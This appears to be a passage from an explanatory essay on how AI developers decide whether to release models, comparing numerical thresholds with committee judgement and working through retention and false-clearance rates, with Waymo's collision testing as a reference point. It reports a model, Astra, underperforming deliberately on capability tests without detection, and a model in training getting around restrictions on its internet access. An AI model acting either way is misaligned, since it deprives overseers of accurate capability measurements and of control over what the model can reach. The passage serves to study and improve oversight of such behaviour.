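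Some of the underlying evaluations do have an explicit standard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes simulated emergencies caused by other road users, such as a car suddenly cutting across the road. Waymo compares the software's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of a model of an attentive, sober human driver.

This comparison defines the threshold more clearly than "sufficiently minimised" does. But performance in these simulations covers only some of the ways a driverless car can cause harm. Software that avoids collisions very well could still have a security flaw, or stop where it blocks an ambulance. Separate criteria prevent good results in simulated emergencies from hiding such problems, but only if reviewers treat each criterion as mandatory.

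Driverless cars also provide better evidence of errors after release. Collisions are easier to count than attempts to misuse a language model, and companies can compare the number per mile with that of human drivers. These data can reveal unacceptable software that the process cleared, but not acceptable software that it held back, since that software never carried passengers. To estimate how often the process holds back acceptable software, a company would have to investigate some of the rejected versions further.

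### Judgement and its error rates

One good reason not to let numerical thresholds alone decide a release is that a score may not measure what it appears to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can develop attacks from known security flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws and asked experts to try the model on well-protected software. A fixed rule based only on the ExploitBench score could have produced the correct rating from answers the model had memorized.

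Scores can also understate what a model can do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was able to underperform deliberately without being detected, so a passing score on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities may be unreliable when the model is most capable. Reviewers can take this into account when they weigh the evidence themselves, but not when they apply a rule that only counts verdicts.

New models may also create risks that nobody considered when choosing the evaluations, so a numerical threshold for release could give a false sense of precision. OpenAI regards a rigorous safety case for each model as an aspiration, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company considers it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

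These arguments support using judgement, but judgement doesn't remove the two errors. Any process that releases some models and holds others has a retention rate and a false-clearance rate, whether or not anyone has calculated them. The rates are just harder to measure when the process is informal.

Judgement can make release decisions better or worse. For example, a pass-all gate might clear 54% of 500 acceptable candidates and 1% of 500 unacceptable ones. A committee might then review every candidate the gate held back, and release 80% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the unacceptable ones.

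| | Acceptable candidates released | Unacceptable candidates released | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 270 | 5 | 98% |
| Gate and committee | 454 | About 55 | 89% |

The committee is right about most candidates it reviews, and it raises retention from 54% to 91%. It also releases about 50 additional unacceptable candidates, ten times as many as the gate cleared by itself. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful those releases would be. A committee that could add objections but not waive failures would instead lower retention and release fewer unacceptable candidates.

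A committee can also make errors in different risk areas correlated. If the same people judge every area and wrongly trust the same monitoring system, they may make the same mistake in each area. Separate reviewers would help only if they didn't all rely on the same faulty evidence.

Developers could measure these errors while still relying on judgement. They could put models with deliberately created flaws through the normal review without telling reviewers which ones they were. If the reviewers cleared none of 59 such models, the developer could be 95% confident that the false-clearance rate for that kind of flaw was below 5%. Including acceptable models would show how often reviewers hold them back. Having two groups review the same evidence separately would take less work. Frequent disagreement would show that at least one group was often wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove that either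 was right.

The rates also depend on whether people follow the procedure. For the most serious monitoring alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In an incident on 20 September 2026, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. It isn't clear whether this alert was in the most serious category, so the delay may not have broken the rule. An estimate based only on the written procedure would miss such delays, whether the procedure uses numerical thresholds or judgement.
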